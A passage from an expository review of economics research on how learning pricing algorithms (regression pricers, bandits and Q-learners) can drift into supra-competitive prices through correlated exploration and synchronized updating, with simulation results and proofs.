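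The example with a = b = 1 and c = 1/2 shows how quickly this can happen. The Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose two firms each explored prices around 0.5 for ten periods, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and zero correlation between their prices over those periods. Without noise in sales, the firms continue as follows.

| Period after exploration | Correlation in past prices | Price both firms charge |
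|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the first period after exploration, each firm correctly calculates its best reply to a rival whose price averages 0.5, so both prices rise. Each firm's regression now includes a period in which the firm raised its price and lost few customers, so the fitted line becomes flatter and the firm's next price is higher still.

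To prove that this is general, Baek and colleagues let the exploration phase and the later pricing phase both become very long. Random fluctuations then average out and prices follow a deterministic path. Let τ be the total time elapsed divided by the length of the exploration phase. Let P be a firm's current price, U the average of its past prices, and V the accumulated covariance between two firms' prices. With subscripts for the two firms,

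dU₁/dτ = (P₁ − U₁)/τ and dV/dτ = (P₁ − U₁)(P₂ − U₂).

The covariance grows whenever both firms charge more than their past averages, or both charge less. The proof's central step is that once all firms are on the same side of their averages, they stay there. Suppose all of them are moving up and one firm's price falls back to its average. Its average, variance and covariance then stop changing, so its fitted slope also stops changing. Its rivals' averages are still rising, which raises the firm's intercept and keeps its price from dropping below its average. The correlation therefore never turns negative, and each firm charges at least its best reply to its rivals' average price. This rules out a long-run price below Nash, because the firm with the lowest price would then have a reason to raise it. A further argument rules out convergence to exactly the Nash price.

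The result holds if every firm starts above its best reply to its rivals' average exploration prices, or if every firm starts below it. Baek and colleagues call these two regions of starting prices best-response cones. For two firms, the cones are wedges that meet at the Nash price, one above it and one below. In the example, the best reply to a rival price r is 0.5 + 0.25r. Firms that explored around 0.80 and 0.75 are in the upper wedge, since their best replies are 0.69 and 0.70 and both will cut their prices. Firms that explored around 0.90 and 0.70 are outside both wedges, since their best replies are 0.675 and 0.725 and one will cut its price while the other raises it.

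If all firms explored around the same average, the theory also predicts how high prices end up. As the random variation in the exploration prices shrinks to zero, the long-run price approaches

- the common exploration average, if this lies between the Nash and monopoly prices;
- the monopoly price, if the average lies below Nash or above monopoly (or the highest allowed price, if that is below the monopoly price).

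Firms that explored around 0.75 therefore stay near 0.75, whereas firms that explored around 0.60 end up near 1.00. The first pair begins by cutting prices together, which soon creates the correlation at which their current average price is steady. A very small cut is enough because the data contain little random variation. The second pair has to raise prices to at least the Nash price. This joint rise is much larger than the random variation, so an unusually low starting price is a reason to expect a correlation close to 1 and a final price close to the monopoly level.

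For two firms, the wedges cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of exploration averages, whatever the demand parameters. For more firms, Baek and colleagues assume that exploration prices cluster, with two firms drawing their averages at random from a band around the Nash price and the rest drawing theirs from the interval between those two averages. The probability that the firms start in one of these regions is then also at least 1/4. With c/b = 1/2, the bound is 37.5% for two firms and 42% for ten.

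The clustering assumption matters a lot, because if each firm drew its average independently from the whole range of allowed prices, the probability would shrink exponentially as the number of firms grew. But prices can also end up above Nash from starting points outside the regions. In a calculation for ten firms with clustered exploration, about 79% of the price intervals led to an average price above Nash. The average over all intervals was 0.76, compared with a Nash price of 0.67. The lowest outcome was 0.65, only slightly below Nash.

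With limited data, the outcome also depends on chance. Two firms that explored prices around 0.66, just below the Nash price, ended near the Nash price in roughly a quarter of 2,500 simulated runs and near the monopoly price in the rest.

### Simulated rents in Boston

The proofs assume identical firms and linear demand. To test whether the effect also occurs in a more realistic market, Baek and colleagues simulated apartment rents in central Boston, using census survey data and a demand model by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024). The market has 801 representative apartments and 920 representative households, which differ in income and preferences. Each apartment acts as a separate firm. It fits a curve that predicts its market share from its own rent alone, then charges the rent that is optimal under that curve.

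Baek and colleagues made the observed rents the Nash benchmark by choosing each apartment's cost so that its observed rent would be the best reply to all the others. The rents that would maximise joint profit are about 25% higher. The main experiment had 50 periods of exploration, with average rents between 20% below and 30% above the benchmark, followed by 450 periods of optimisation.

The median rent ended above the benchmark for most of these starting levels. Even the tenth-percentile rent did, except when exploration was near the benchmark. Rents were highest when exploration had been well below or well above it, as in the theory. The effect was weaker when exploration levels differed more between apartments or when each apartment's random price changes were larger. In a separate experiment, rents were above the benchmark after five periods of optimisation, and most of the increase came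 within the first 50. If landlords reset rents monthly, 50 periods would take just over four years.

These simulations show that the effect does not depend on linear demand or identical products. They cannot show that actual Boston rents are too high, because they assume that observed rents are competitive. They also have all landlords explore rents around a common multiple of their apartments' benchmark rents, so apart from some scatter the landlords begin on the same side of those benchmarks, which is the condition under which the theory predicts high prices.

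### Why continuing experiments lead to a different price

In the example with two firms that explored around 0.5, the independent random prices from the exploration phase contribute 0.025 to each firm's sum of squared deviations. By the fifth period after exploration, the joint rise in prices has added about 0.24, all of it shared. If the firms run no more experiments, the independent part stays at 0.025 and the correlation between their prices remains high.

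Now suppose both firms add an independent random deviation, again with a standard deviation of 0.05, to every price they charge. Each period adds about 0.0025 to the independent part, for a total of 0.25 after 100 periods, which on its own would reduce the correlation from 0.91 to 0.47. Prices would then fall together, so the correlation would fade more slowly than this calculation suggests. It would still fade, because new independent data keep arriving while the joint price movements shrink as prices settle.

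Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that prices converge to Nash if the firms' independent experiments never shrink. If the experiments shrink over time, prices may not converge to Nash even if the experiments never stop. The usual advice to a lone seller is to let total price variation grow only with the square root of time, because larger experiments reduce revenue. When competing firms that ignore each other's prices follow this advice, the long-run price differs from run to run. Of three simulated runs of the same market, one ended near the Nash price, one near the monopoly price and one in between.

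Light and Wang's experiments also shrink, but independent ones still lead to Nash prices because each seller uses only the latest batch of data. No central price moves during a batch, so all the price variation in it comes from the experiments. Wu and Zeevi's firms, like those of Baek and colleagues, fit their line to the whole price history, including the periods in which prices rose or fell together. A firm that discards old data can therefore avoid the bias with small experiments, as long as its rivals' experiments are independent of its own.

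Wu and Zeevi argue that competition pushes firms to run experiments that large. The bias in a firm's estimated slope is c × Cov(r, p)/Var(p), so the firm that varies its price most tends to have the smallest bias. They find that a firm whose price variation dominates its rivals' loses little revenue in the long run, while the others keep losing revenue. Each firm therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rivals, until prices reach the Nash equilibrium and all the firms permanently lose revenue to large experiments.

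A firm can avoid that cost by including its rivals' prices in the regression. In Wu and Zeevi's model, such firms learn the true demand function, earn strictly more than firms that leave those prices out, and bring the market to the competitive outcome. This weakens Hansen and colleagues' suggestion that firms may want to remain "willfully misspecified", at least for firms that choose their method individually. But a firm can act on this incentive only if it can observe its rivals' prices and notices that it is losing revenue, which its sales forecasts do not show.

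## Simulated markets of bandit pricers, with noise and with different algorithms

Bandit programs judge each price by the profits it has earned, without fitting a demand curve. The theorem that two UCB programs end up at the high price covers only two prices and profits without random shocks. With a third price, the proof can fail even without shocks. Suppose two firms in the market with a Nash price of 0.4 and a monopoly price of 0.8 can charge 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. One firm tries the prices in that order, and the other tries 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. When the first firm charges 0.4, it earns 0.192 because its rival charges 0.6. When the second charges 0.4, it earns 0.24 because its rival charges 0.8. Their records differ, so they may choose different prices in round four. With dozens of prices, this is almost certain to happen unless both programs try new prices in the same fixed order. Researchers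 have therefore had to use simulations to find out whether prices still end up high.

### UCB with 91 prices and noisy profits

Hansen and colleagues simulated this market with 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of one cent. Both firms used UCB-tuned, a version of UCB that explores a price less if its profits vary little. In round t, the index of a price that the firm has charged n times is

index = average profit + √((ln t / n) × min(1/4, V)),

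where V is the variance of the profits recorded at that price plus √(2 ln t / n). The program also drops a price for good once the top of its confidence range falls below the bottom of another price's range. Each run lasted two million rounds, and the researchers took the last 1,000 as the long run. They did 500 runs at each of seven noise levels.

In every round, a random shock raised or lowered each firm's profit. Hansen and colleagues describe the size of these shocks with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1 divided by the largest possible shock. At a ratio of 10, shocks range from −0.1 to 0.1, and at a ratio of 1/10 they range from −10 to 10. Even at a ratio of 10, shocks can be large relative to a firm's profit, which never exceeds 0.324 before shocks. That profit differs by only 0.048 between when both firms charge 0.8 and when both charge 0.4. To estimate the average profit at one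 price with a standard error of 0.048, a firm needs two rounds at that price if the ratio is 10, but about 14,500 if it is 1/10.

The table lists median long-run prices. "Joint owner" is a single UCB program that prices both products. The last column is the share of runs in which the two UCB firms' prices were less than a cent apart.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Joint owner | Two UCB firms | Two ε-greedy firms | UCB firm and price matcher | UCB firms within a cent |
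|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 1/5 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 2/5 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 69% |

Two UCB firms price a little above the Nash price of 0.40 when noise is heavy, but they charge 0.75 when it is light, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.88. The median gap between their prices also shrinks from 15 cents to zero as noise falls.

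Each firm could earn more by charging less, given its rival's prices. At the lightest noise level, a firm earns 81% of what the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices, compared with 95% at the heaviest. The demand formula gives a similar result. If both firms charge 0.75, each earns 0.191, but either could earn 0.240 by alone cutting its price to about 0.52.

The near-competitive prices under heavy noise are weaker evidence than they seem. Hansen and colleagues report that the joint owner's price never differs significantly from 0.80, yet its median is only 0.66 at a ratio of 1/10. UCB-tuned caps its bonus at a level suited to payoffs between 0 and 1. With shocks of up to 10, the capped bonus is only about a third of the standard error, so a run of bad luck can make the program abandon a good price. Some of the UCB firms in the top row have probably failed to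 learn anything precise, rather than learned to compete.

### Removing the correlation and forcing it

If correlated experimentation causes the high prices, they should disappear when the firms explore independently and return when something makes their prices move together. Hansen and colleagues tested both predictions.

In the first test, both firms used ε-greedy with ε = 0.01, so each picked a random price in 1% of rounds. Their prices ended at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. A joint owner using the same algorithm reached 0.79 or 0.80, so the firms' low prices were not due to a failure to learn. Precise profit data are therefore not enough to produce high prices.

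In the second test, one firm used UCB while the other copied its price in real time. The UCB firm's price was then almost the same as the joint owner's at every noise level. A firm whose rival always matches its price faces the same demand as a joint owner, so its best price is 0.8. At a ratio of 1/5, this firm charged 0.71, whereas two independent UCB firms facing equally large shocks charged 0.45. Noise therefore lowers prices by making the two firms' experiments less correlated, rather than directly.

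Each control also changes something besides the correlation. ε-greedy never stops exploring, while UCB explores less over time. A price matcher immediately matches every price cut, so a rival cannot undercut it, and a firm that used such a rule would fail Harrington's illustrative test. The second control therefore shows what perfect correlation does to a UCB program, but not how two independent programs become correlated.

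Hansen and colleagues also ran simulations with a different demand model and a different algorithm. With logit demand, and parameters that keep the Nash and monopoly prices at 0.40 and 0.80, two UCB firms charged 0.53 under the heaviest noise and 0.79 under the lightest. The other simulations replaced UCB with the Gittins index, an older rule that rates each option by the sure payment a decision-maker would accept instead of continuing to try it. Prices stayed at about 0.45 up to a ratio of 1 and reached only 0.66 at a ratio of 10, after 200,000 rounds. In all these variants prices rise as noise falls, but they start to rise at different noise levels. With logit demand they had already reached 0.69 at a ratio of 2/5.

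Run length may also matter. With ten million rounds of UCB-tuned, the median price was 0.63 instead of 0.48 at a ratio of 2/5, and 0.70 instead of 0.75 at a ratio of 10. These results come from only 96 runs per noise level, and Hansen and colleagues call them statistically indistinguishable from the main ones. But a rise at 2/5 would make sense, since more rounds average out more noise. In another variant, the shocks grew or shrank over the course of a run. The pattern remained, which the researchers take as a sign that noise matters most at the start, when it can keep the programs from synchronizing.

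### Deterministic, partly random and random programs

Hansen and colleagues varied the noise in the market, while Douglas and colleagues used noiseless prisoner's dilemmas with many different profits and varied how random the programs were.

| Programs | Runs in which both rank the high price first |
|---|---|
| Identical UCB programs that start together | All |
| UCB programs with unequal exploration bonuses | 41.3% of 73,000 |
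| Identical UCB programs, one of which starts 1 to 99 rounds late | 37.7% of 71,000 |
| Random prices for a fixed period, then a permanent choice | 25% after one random round, falling towards zero with more |
| ε-greedy with fading exploration | Almost none to almost all, depending on the profits |
| ε-greedy with constant exploration | None in the long run |

The first and last rows follow from theorems, which the simulations confirmed. The second and third rows are more informative, because no theorem covers programs that differ or start at different times. Such programs cannot stay perfectly synchronized, yet more than a third of the runs ended with both programs ranking the high price first. The length of the delay made little difference, with a rate of 38.6% for delays of under 20 rounds and 36.0% for delays of 80 rounds or more.

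Douglas and colleagues drew the profits and the exploration bonuses at random, so 41.3% is the share of their chosen range of settings that leads to the high price. These percentages don't measure the chance of high prices in a real market. Within that range, each combination of profits and unequal bonuses always gives the same result, but a tiny change in either can reverse it. The researchers found no clear pattern in these reversals, so the only practical way to learn the outcome with unequal UCB programs is to run them.

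They also simulated a market with 100 prices between 0 and 10, a cost of 1 and a Nash price of 3. Over 100,000 rounds, firms with constant ε-greedy exploration tended to learn prices near 3, while firms whose exploration faded generally learned higher ones. Programs that explored for a fixed period learned higher prices when that period was shorter. Without noise in demand, two UCB programs learned to charge 10, the maximum. We can infer little from this about how far prices might rise elsewhere, because customers in this model buy from one of the two firms at any price, so joint profit keeps growing with the price up to the maximum. When the researchers added noise to demand, UCB generally priced lower than the programs that explored for a fixed period.

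### Pairs of different programs

The ε-greedy control replaced both firms' programs at once. A sharper test is to keep one firm on UCB and change only its rival's program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* includes such pairings in five two-firm markets, which cover linear demand, logit demand and demand that goes entirely to the cheapest seller. Firms chose from 21 prices for 250,000 rounds, without noise, and each experiment had ten runs. The rivals used UCB-tuned, ε-greedy, Exp3 with a constant exploration rate, or Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each price's average profit, draws one value from each distribution and charges the price with the highest draw.

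Among the pairings of these four algorithms, only UCB against UCB sustained high prices. UCB against ε-greedy ended slightly above the Nash price, and the other pairs ended close to it. UCB therefore does not favor high prices regardless of its rival. When the rival's prices vary independently, UCB undercuts them often enough to learn that lower prices are more profitable. However, the two programs do not have to be identical. In a further experiment with logit demand, UCB-tuned and plain UCB together reached prices noticeably above Nash. Two Q-learners with memory did so too.

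Pairs of Exp3 programs came close to the Nash price after roughly 50,000 rounds and pairs of Thompson samplers sooner, with little variation between runs. Two UCB programs raised and lowered their prices erratically throughout a run, and their average price differed widely between runs. They were random only in how they broke ties, including the order in which they first tried the prices. As the three-price example illustrates, a random opening order is enough to give two identical programs different records. The UCB programs also never dropped a price for good, unlike those of Hansen and colleagues, which may be part of why their prices did not settle down.

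### More sellers, late entry and a larger market

The linear market in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* extends easily to ten sellers, because each firm's sales depend on the average of its rivals' prices. The Nash price stays at 0.4 and the monopoly price at 0.8 as firms are added, so results can be compared across market sizes. When every seller used UCB, prices fell as the number of sellers grew but were still above Nash with ten. Replacing one UCB program with a different algorithm lowered prices further, but not to the competitive level. When each firm has nine rivals, one seller that moves out of step changes the average rival price by only a ninth of its own price change, so the others' experiments can remain correlated. In ten-seller markets that mixed UCB with Exp3, prices exceeded the Nash level only if a majority used UCB.

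The paper concludes that high prices are an exception, confined to sellers that all use the same version of certain algorithms. Its own additional experiments suggest that this is too strong. In one of them, a second seller entered a logit market after the first had been alone there for 50,000 rounds. Whether both used Exp3 or both used Thompson sampling, prices fell after the entry but did not reach the competitive level in the remaining 200,000 rounds. This happened because the first seller had learned while alone that low prices earn little, and needed a long time to outweigh that earlier data, not because of correlated experimentation. With Exp3, the probability of a low price can shrink so far that a computer rounds it to zero, which would make the mistake permanent.

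Another experiment used a demand model of the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products from five firms. A separate program priced each product and received its firm's total profit as feedback. With Exp3, prices rose steeply at first and then declined, slowly in one of the two local markets tested. With Thompson sampling, about half of the runs in one market ended with high prices after 500,000 rounds. The paper suggests that learning was slow because so many interacting products made the feedback noisy. When each program received only its own product's profit, prices became competitive quickly. Five runs of each version are too few to show how common or lasting the high prices would be, but they did occur with two algorithms that are not forms of UCB.

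### How far the results depend on the settings

In the proofs for identical programs, both firms choose the same price in every round after the first two. The simulations show that high prices can survive noise, dozens of possible prices, more than two sellers, and programs that are similar but not identical. How high prices rise, and how soon, depends on choices the researchers made.

One such choice is the number of rounds. If a round lasts 15 minutes, 250,000 rounds take about seven years and two million take 57. Few products keep the same demand and the same competitors for that long. The early part of a run may therefore be more relevant than its end, but the evidence on early prices is mixed. Two UCB programs in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* charged high prices on average from early on, whereas the cereal prices that rose with Exp3 later fell.

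A firm also partly chooses its own noise level. Hansen and colleagues note that a round can be a fixed interval or a fixed number of customers, such as 100. If customers decide independently, a round with a hundred times as many customers has a tenth of the noise in profit per customer. In the simulations, that would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 1/10 to 1 and the price set by two UCB firms from 0.47 to 0.64, provided that they still played as many rounds. Changing prices less often could therefore make high prices more likely.

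Demand stays fixed in all three sets of simulations. Hansen and colleagues name changing demand as an open question, along with firms that change their prices at different times. Shocks that both firms share could matter a great deal. If two identical UCB programs started in the same state and received exactly the same shock in every round, their records and prices would stay identical however large the shocks were. The programs would separate only through noise that affects one firm and not the other. Holidays, weather and sales events move demand for competing products together, so even a very noisy market can do little to break the correlation.

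## Simulated Q-learners that update one price or every price

Two bandit programs that keep trying random prices end up near the Nash price, because each program's trials are independent of the other's. Q-learners that explore the same way can still settle on high prices. Their prices depend largely on whether they update asynchronously, revising only the estimate for the price they charged, or synchronously, revising the estimates for all prices.

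### One market, three updating rules

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) changed only the updating rule. Two firms sell identical products that cost 2 per unit to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10, and firms with equal prices split the sale. Each firm chooses from 100 equally spaced prices between 0.01 and 10. The monopoly price is 10. Because the prices form a grid, there are two Nash prices, 2.03 and 2.13.

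The programs have no memory and a discount factor of zero, so they cannot learn threats. Their learning rate is 0.1, and they always charge the price with the highest estimate. They explore only because the researchers drew the starting estimates at random between 10 and 20, above the maximum of 8 that a firm can earn. Every price therefore earns less than its estimate at first, and the program moves on to another.

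The third rule in the experiment lies between asynchronous and synchronous updating. The program uses only its own cost, its own sales and the fact that demand slopes down. If it charged 6 and sold nothing, it would have sold nothing at 9 either, so it also lowers its estimate for 9. If it charged 6 and sold half a unit, it could have sold at most half a unit at 9, for a profit of at most 3.5. If its estimate for 9 is above 3.5, it lowers the estimate towards 3.5. By the same logic, it raises estimates that are too low for prices below the one it charged.

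The table lists the final prices in 100 runs of each rule.

| Updating rule | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Using only downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

With synchronous updating, all runs reached the Nash price within about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, prices tended to rise before settling, which took up to 4,600 periods.

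In one asynchronous run that Asker and colleagues traced, the first firm's estimates kept falling for more than a thousand periods. In period 1,119, a price of 8.89 became the first to earn more than its estimate, and the firm stayed with it. The rival was charging more and sold nothing, so its estimates continued to fall until the rival also settled on 8.89 in period 1,645.

Two firms stay at a price once both rank it first and the profit each earns there is at least as high as all their other estimates. At 8.34, each firm earns 3.17. At 4, each earns only 1, so the firms would stay there only if all their other estimates had fallen to 1 or less. Firms therefore settle more easily on a high price than on a low one. A firm at 8.34 could nearly double its profit by charging one step less. But its estimate for the lower price dates from earlier periods, including some when the rival undercut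 it, and asynchronous updating corrects that estimate only if the firm charges the lower price again.

A longer paper by the same economists, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), proves that this contrast does not depend on the details of demand. If synchronous learners with a discount factor of zero settle on a pair of prices, those prices must be a Nash equilibrium. Asynchronous learners can settle on any price on the grid if their starting estimates vary enough. The first result does not show that synchronous learners always settle, although they did in every run.

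### More firms and more exploration

High prices became rarer as Asker and colleagues added firms. With three asynchronous learners, 71.5% of 1,000 runs ended above the Nash level, but the median price was only 2.84. With five firms the share was 12.1%, and with ten it was 0.1%. But competition between identical products is unusually intense because the cheapest firm takes every customer. With logit demand, in which a more expensive firm keeps some customers, 60.6% of runs with six firms still ended above Nash. Many of these prices were probably not far above Nash. With five firms, the median was 2.43, compared with 2.33 for synchronous learners.

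Trying random prices lowered final prices, but not to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues let two asynchronous learners pick random prices with a gradually declining probability for 10,000 periods, then stopped the random choices and waited for prices to settle. The median final price was 6.27 when the probability had fallen to 10% by the end of that phase, and 4.15 when it had fallen only to 40%. Even 4.15 is about twice the Nash price, although each learner in those runs had tried every price at least 48 times. Few firms would accept the cost of charging random prices that often.

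According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) attribute the "seemingly collusive outcomes" of Q-learners to a lack of exploration. The experiments above partly fit this view, since more exploration lowered prices. But the synchronous learners reached the Nash price without any random trials, so exploration is not the only remedy.

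### When the estimates become coupled

Banchio and Mantegazza explain both findings with one theory. Q-learning is hard to analyse directly because every step depends on chance. They therefore let the programs play n times as often and make each revision n times smaller. As n grows, the random differences average out, and each estimate follows a smooth path. Its speed is the revision that the program would make on average:

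speed of Q(a) = λ × (probability of charging a) × [expected profit at a + δ × (highest current Q-value) − Q(a)].

The probability appears in the formula because an asynchronous learner revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. With ε-greedy exploration and two prices, a firm that ranks 0.8 first revises its estimate for 0.8 with probability 1 − ε/2 and its estimate for 0.4 with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, it revises the estimate for 0.8 nineteen times as often. Once it ranks 0.4 first, these proportions reverse. Under synchronous updating, the formula doesn't include the probability, and the firm learns about both prices at the same rate.

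As long as each firm's ranking of the two prices stays the same, the equations are linear and easy to solve. They are harder to solve where a firm's two estimates are equal, because its behaviour changes abruptly there. If joint high pricing raises the low price's estimate above the high price's, and joint low pricing pushes it back down, the system stays where the two estimates are equal. The firms then alternate between the prices, and in the continuous limit they spend a fixed share of time on each.

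Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They derive the condition for it in a game in which two players each decide whether to put two dollars into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but both earn more if both invest. Cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

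At g = 1.8, the exploration rate must reach two thirds to rule out lasting cooperation, but studies of Q-learning usually use 10% or less. For the running example, where the Nash price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8, the same equations give a threshold of about 18%. With ε = 0.1, the two firms would rank 0.8 first about 92% of the time. The discount factor does not affect the threshold. The firms always end up at the low price above the threshold, and they can also end up there below it, depending on their starting estimates.

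The derivation assumes that both players start with the same estimates. If they don't, their estimates follow a chaotic path, but in simulations the share of time spent cooperating stayed close to the formula's prediction.

### A spell of undercutting, period by period

In the running example, let λ = 0.1 and δ = 0, and suppose no random trials occur during these few periods. Both firms have been charging 0.8 and estimate the profit from that price at 0.192. Earlier trials have raised the first firm's estimate for 0.4 to 0.194, so the first firm is about to undercut. The second firm's estimate for 0.4 is 0.178. With asynchronous updating, the estimates then change as follows.

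| Period | Prices charged (first, second firm) | First firm's estimates for 0.4 and 0.8 | Second firm's estimates for 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.194, 0.192 | 0.178, 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.199, 0.192 | 0.178, 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.193, 0.192 | 0.175, 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.188, 0.192 | 0.172, 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.188, 0.192 | 0.172, 0.175 |

In period 1 the second firm earns nothing, which lowers its estimate for 0.8 enough for it to switch to 0.4. Both firms now earn 0.144 and lower their estimates for 0.4. Neither revises its estimate for 0.8, although charging 0.8 against a rival at 0.4 would earn nothing. After period 3, both firms' estimates for 0.8 again exceed their estimates for 0.4, and they return to the high price together.

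The starting estimates in this example make the firms return in the same period, but coupling does not depend on this coincidence. If the second firm's estimate for 0.4 starts at 0.185 instead, then in each of periods 4, 8 and 12, one firm returns to 0.8 before the other, earns nothing and goes back to 0.4. By then, each firm has earned nothing at 0.8 twice, counting the second firm's result in period 1, so their estimates for 0.8 are equal again, at about 0.156. Their estimates for 0.4 also draw closer while both charge it. In period 22, they return to 0.8 together.

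Synchronous learners with the original starting estimates develop differently.

| Period | Prices charged (first, second firm) | First firm's estimates for 0.4 and 0.8 | Second firm's estimates for 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.194, 0.192 | 0.178, 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.199, 0.192 | 0.175, 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.193, 0.173 | 0.172, 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.188, 0.156 | 0.169, 0.140 |
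| 4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.184, 0.140 | 0.166, 0.126 |

These firms also earn less than they expected when both charge the low price. But in each period they also calculate that 0.8 would have earned nothing, so their estimate for 0.8 falls faster than their estimate for 0.4. A synchronous learner would leave the high price from any starting point. In every period, its estimate for the low price minus its estimate for the high price moves a tenth of the way towards either 0.048 or 0.144, depending on the rival's price. Both values are positive, so the difference must become positive and stay positive.

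Banchio and Mantegazza prove this in general for learners that revise all their estimates at the same rate. If one price is strictly best whatever the rivals do, such a learner finds it, even against rivals that use other algorithms. When the best price depends on the rivals' prices, every firm must revise all its estimates at the same rate and explore only a little. The firms then learn prices that remain after repeatedly removing any price that is always worse than some other price. In the market with 100 prices, only the two Nash prices remain.

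Unequal rates can affect more than price levels. Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated two advertisers that could bid on three search keywords: their own brand name, their rival's brand name and a neutral term. Bidding on all three was always the best choice for each advertiser. In 18 of 50 runs, however, both learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Occasionally one bid on its rival's name, both started bidding on all three keywords, and after a period of low profits both stopped bidding on each other's names again.

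### Why averaging bandits escape

Douglas and colleagues proved that averaging bandits reach the low price in the long run if they explore randomly at any constant rate. But a Q-learner in the running example is guaranteed to reach it only if its exploration rate is above 18%. The difference comes from how much a single result can change an estimate.

A Q-learner with a fixed λ gives every new result the same weight, however often it has tried the price, so it learns more slowly about prices it rarely charges. A bandit that averages all past payoffs gives a new result a weight of 1/n after n trials of that price. If it has charged 0.8 in 950 periods and 0.4 in 50, a new result at 0.4 gets nineteen times the weight of one at 0.8, which exactly offsets how rarely it tries 0.4. As long as its probabilities of choosing each price don't change, the bandit therefore learns about both at the same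 rate, which is the condition under which coupling disappears.

When a firm changes its ranking, the rates become unequal for a while, but the firms then no longer move together. Suppose one firm starts to undercut after those 1,000 periods. If its rival is a Q-learner with λ = 0.1, a single period without sales lowers the rival's estimate for 0.8 by 10%. If the rival is an averaging bandit, the same drop takes about 106 such periods. Meanwhile, the undercutting firm adds more than a hundred periods of earning 0.24 to its 50 earlier results at the low price. A few periods in which both firms charge 0.4 can no longer offset those results. A smaller fixed λ does not help a Q-learner in the same way, because it slows all revisions by the same proportion.

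### Trials and price changes that coincide

A firm that explores learns the gain from undercutting only if its rival is not exploring at the same time. Suppose that both firms in the running example rank 0.8 first and use ε = 0.1. If each decides independently when to explore, 0.4 earns 0.235 on average and 0.8 earns 0.182, a difference of 0.053. If they explore just as often but in the same periods, and still draw their prices independently, the rival also charges 0.4 in half of the periods when a firm tries it. The average for 0.4 is then 0.192, compared with 0.187 for 0.8, and the difference falls to 0.005. If the firms also draw the same price, 0.8 earns more on average.

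Coupling also requires firms to change their prices at the same time. After period 3 of the asynchronous example, both firms rank 0.8 first. If only the second firm could change its price at that point, it would sell nothing at 0.8. Its estimate for that price would fall from 0.173 to 0.156, and it would go back to 0.4 at its next opportunity.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* tests this with Q-learners that change their prices at random times. "Asynchronous" in the title refers to the timing of price changes, and all the learners revise only the estimate for the price they charged. When one firm reprices, the other reprices at the same moment with probability q, so the firms always reprice together at q = 1 and almost never do at q = 0. The market has two firms, logit demand and 20 prices, and the learners have no memory and explore at a constant rate.

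Average profits over 100 runs rose with q and were close to the competitive level at q = 0. In a separate experiment with two prices, the firms first repriced together 100,000 times and alternated between high and low prices. The researchers then made the firms reprice at separate, random times. The firms failed to return to the high price together, their estimates fell, and they charged the low price most of the time from then on.

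The paper concludes that high prices among learners without memory are very unlikely in retail markets, where firms change prices in response to their own stock levels and website traffic. This conclusion depends on how independent those events are across firms. A jump in demand can trigger price changes at both firms at once, and a platform that processes sellers' price updates can synchronize them. Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day since 2001. In repeated auctions, bidders act at the same time by design.

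Different timing offers less protection against high prices when the programs have memory. Programs that could see the rival's current price kept their high profits even at q = 0. Programs that saw just the rival's average price since their own last change did so only when q was high. The authors attribute the difference to learned punishment, but that explanation needs to be tested separately.

### Learners that value the future

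Synchronous updating leads to the Nash price only when the learners ignore the future. Asker and colleagues repeated their experiment with a discount factor of 0.95, 25 prices and a memory of both firms' last prices. The median price was 10 with asynchronous updating, 6.25 with synchronous updating and 7.50 with the rule that uses only downward-sloping demand. The highest Nash price was 2.51. Adding a third firm lowered the median to 3.34 for synchronous learners but only to 9.17 for asynchronous learners.

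A synchronous learner with memory still correctly calculates what another price would have earned today, but it must also estimate the value of the situation that price would create tomorrow. If the firms never charge that price, the situation never occurs, and its value stays where the starting estimates or early trials left it. A low value can deter the firm from undercutting even if the rival would not respond. That value can also happen to match the one a trigger strategy would produce.

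Among asynchronous learners on the same 25-price grid, the median price was 8.34 without memory or weight on the future, 8.75 with memory alone, and 10 with both. Most of the increase above the Nash price therefore occurs even when future losses cannot deter the learners. Patient learners may reach a similar price in another way, so this does not prove that the same mechanism accounts for most of their price increase.

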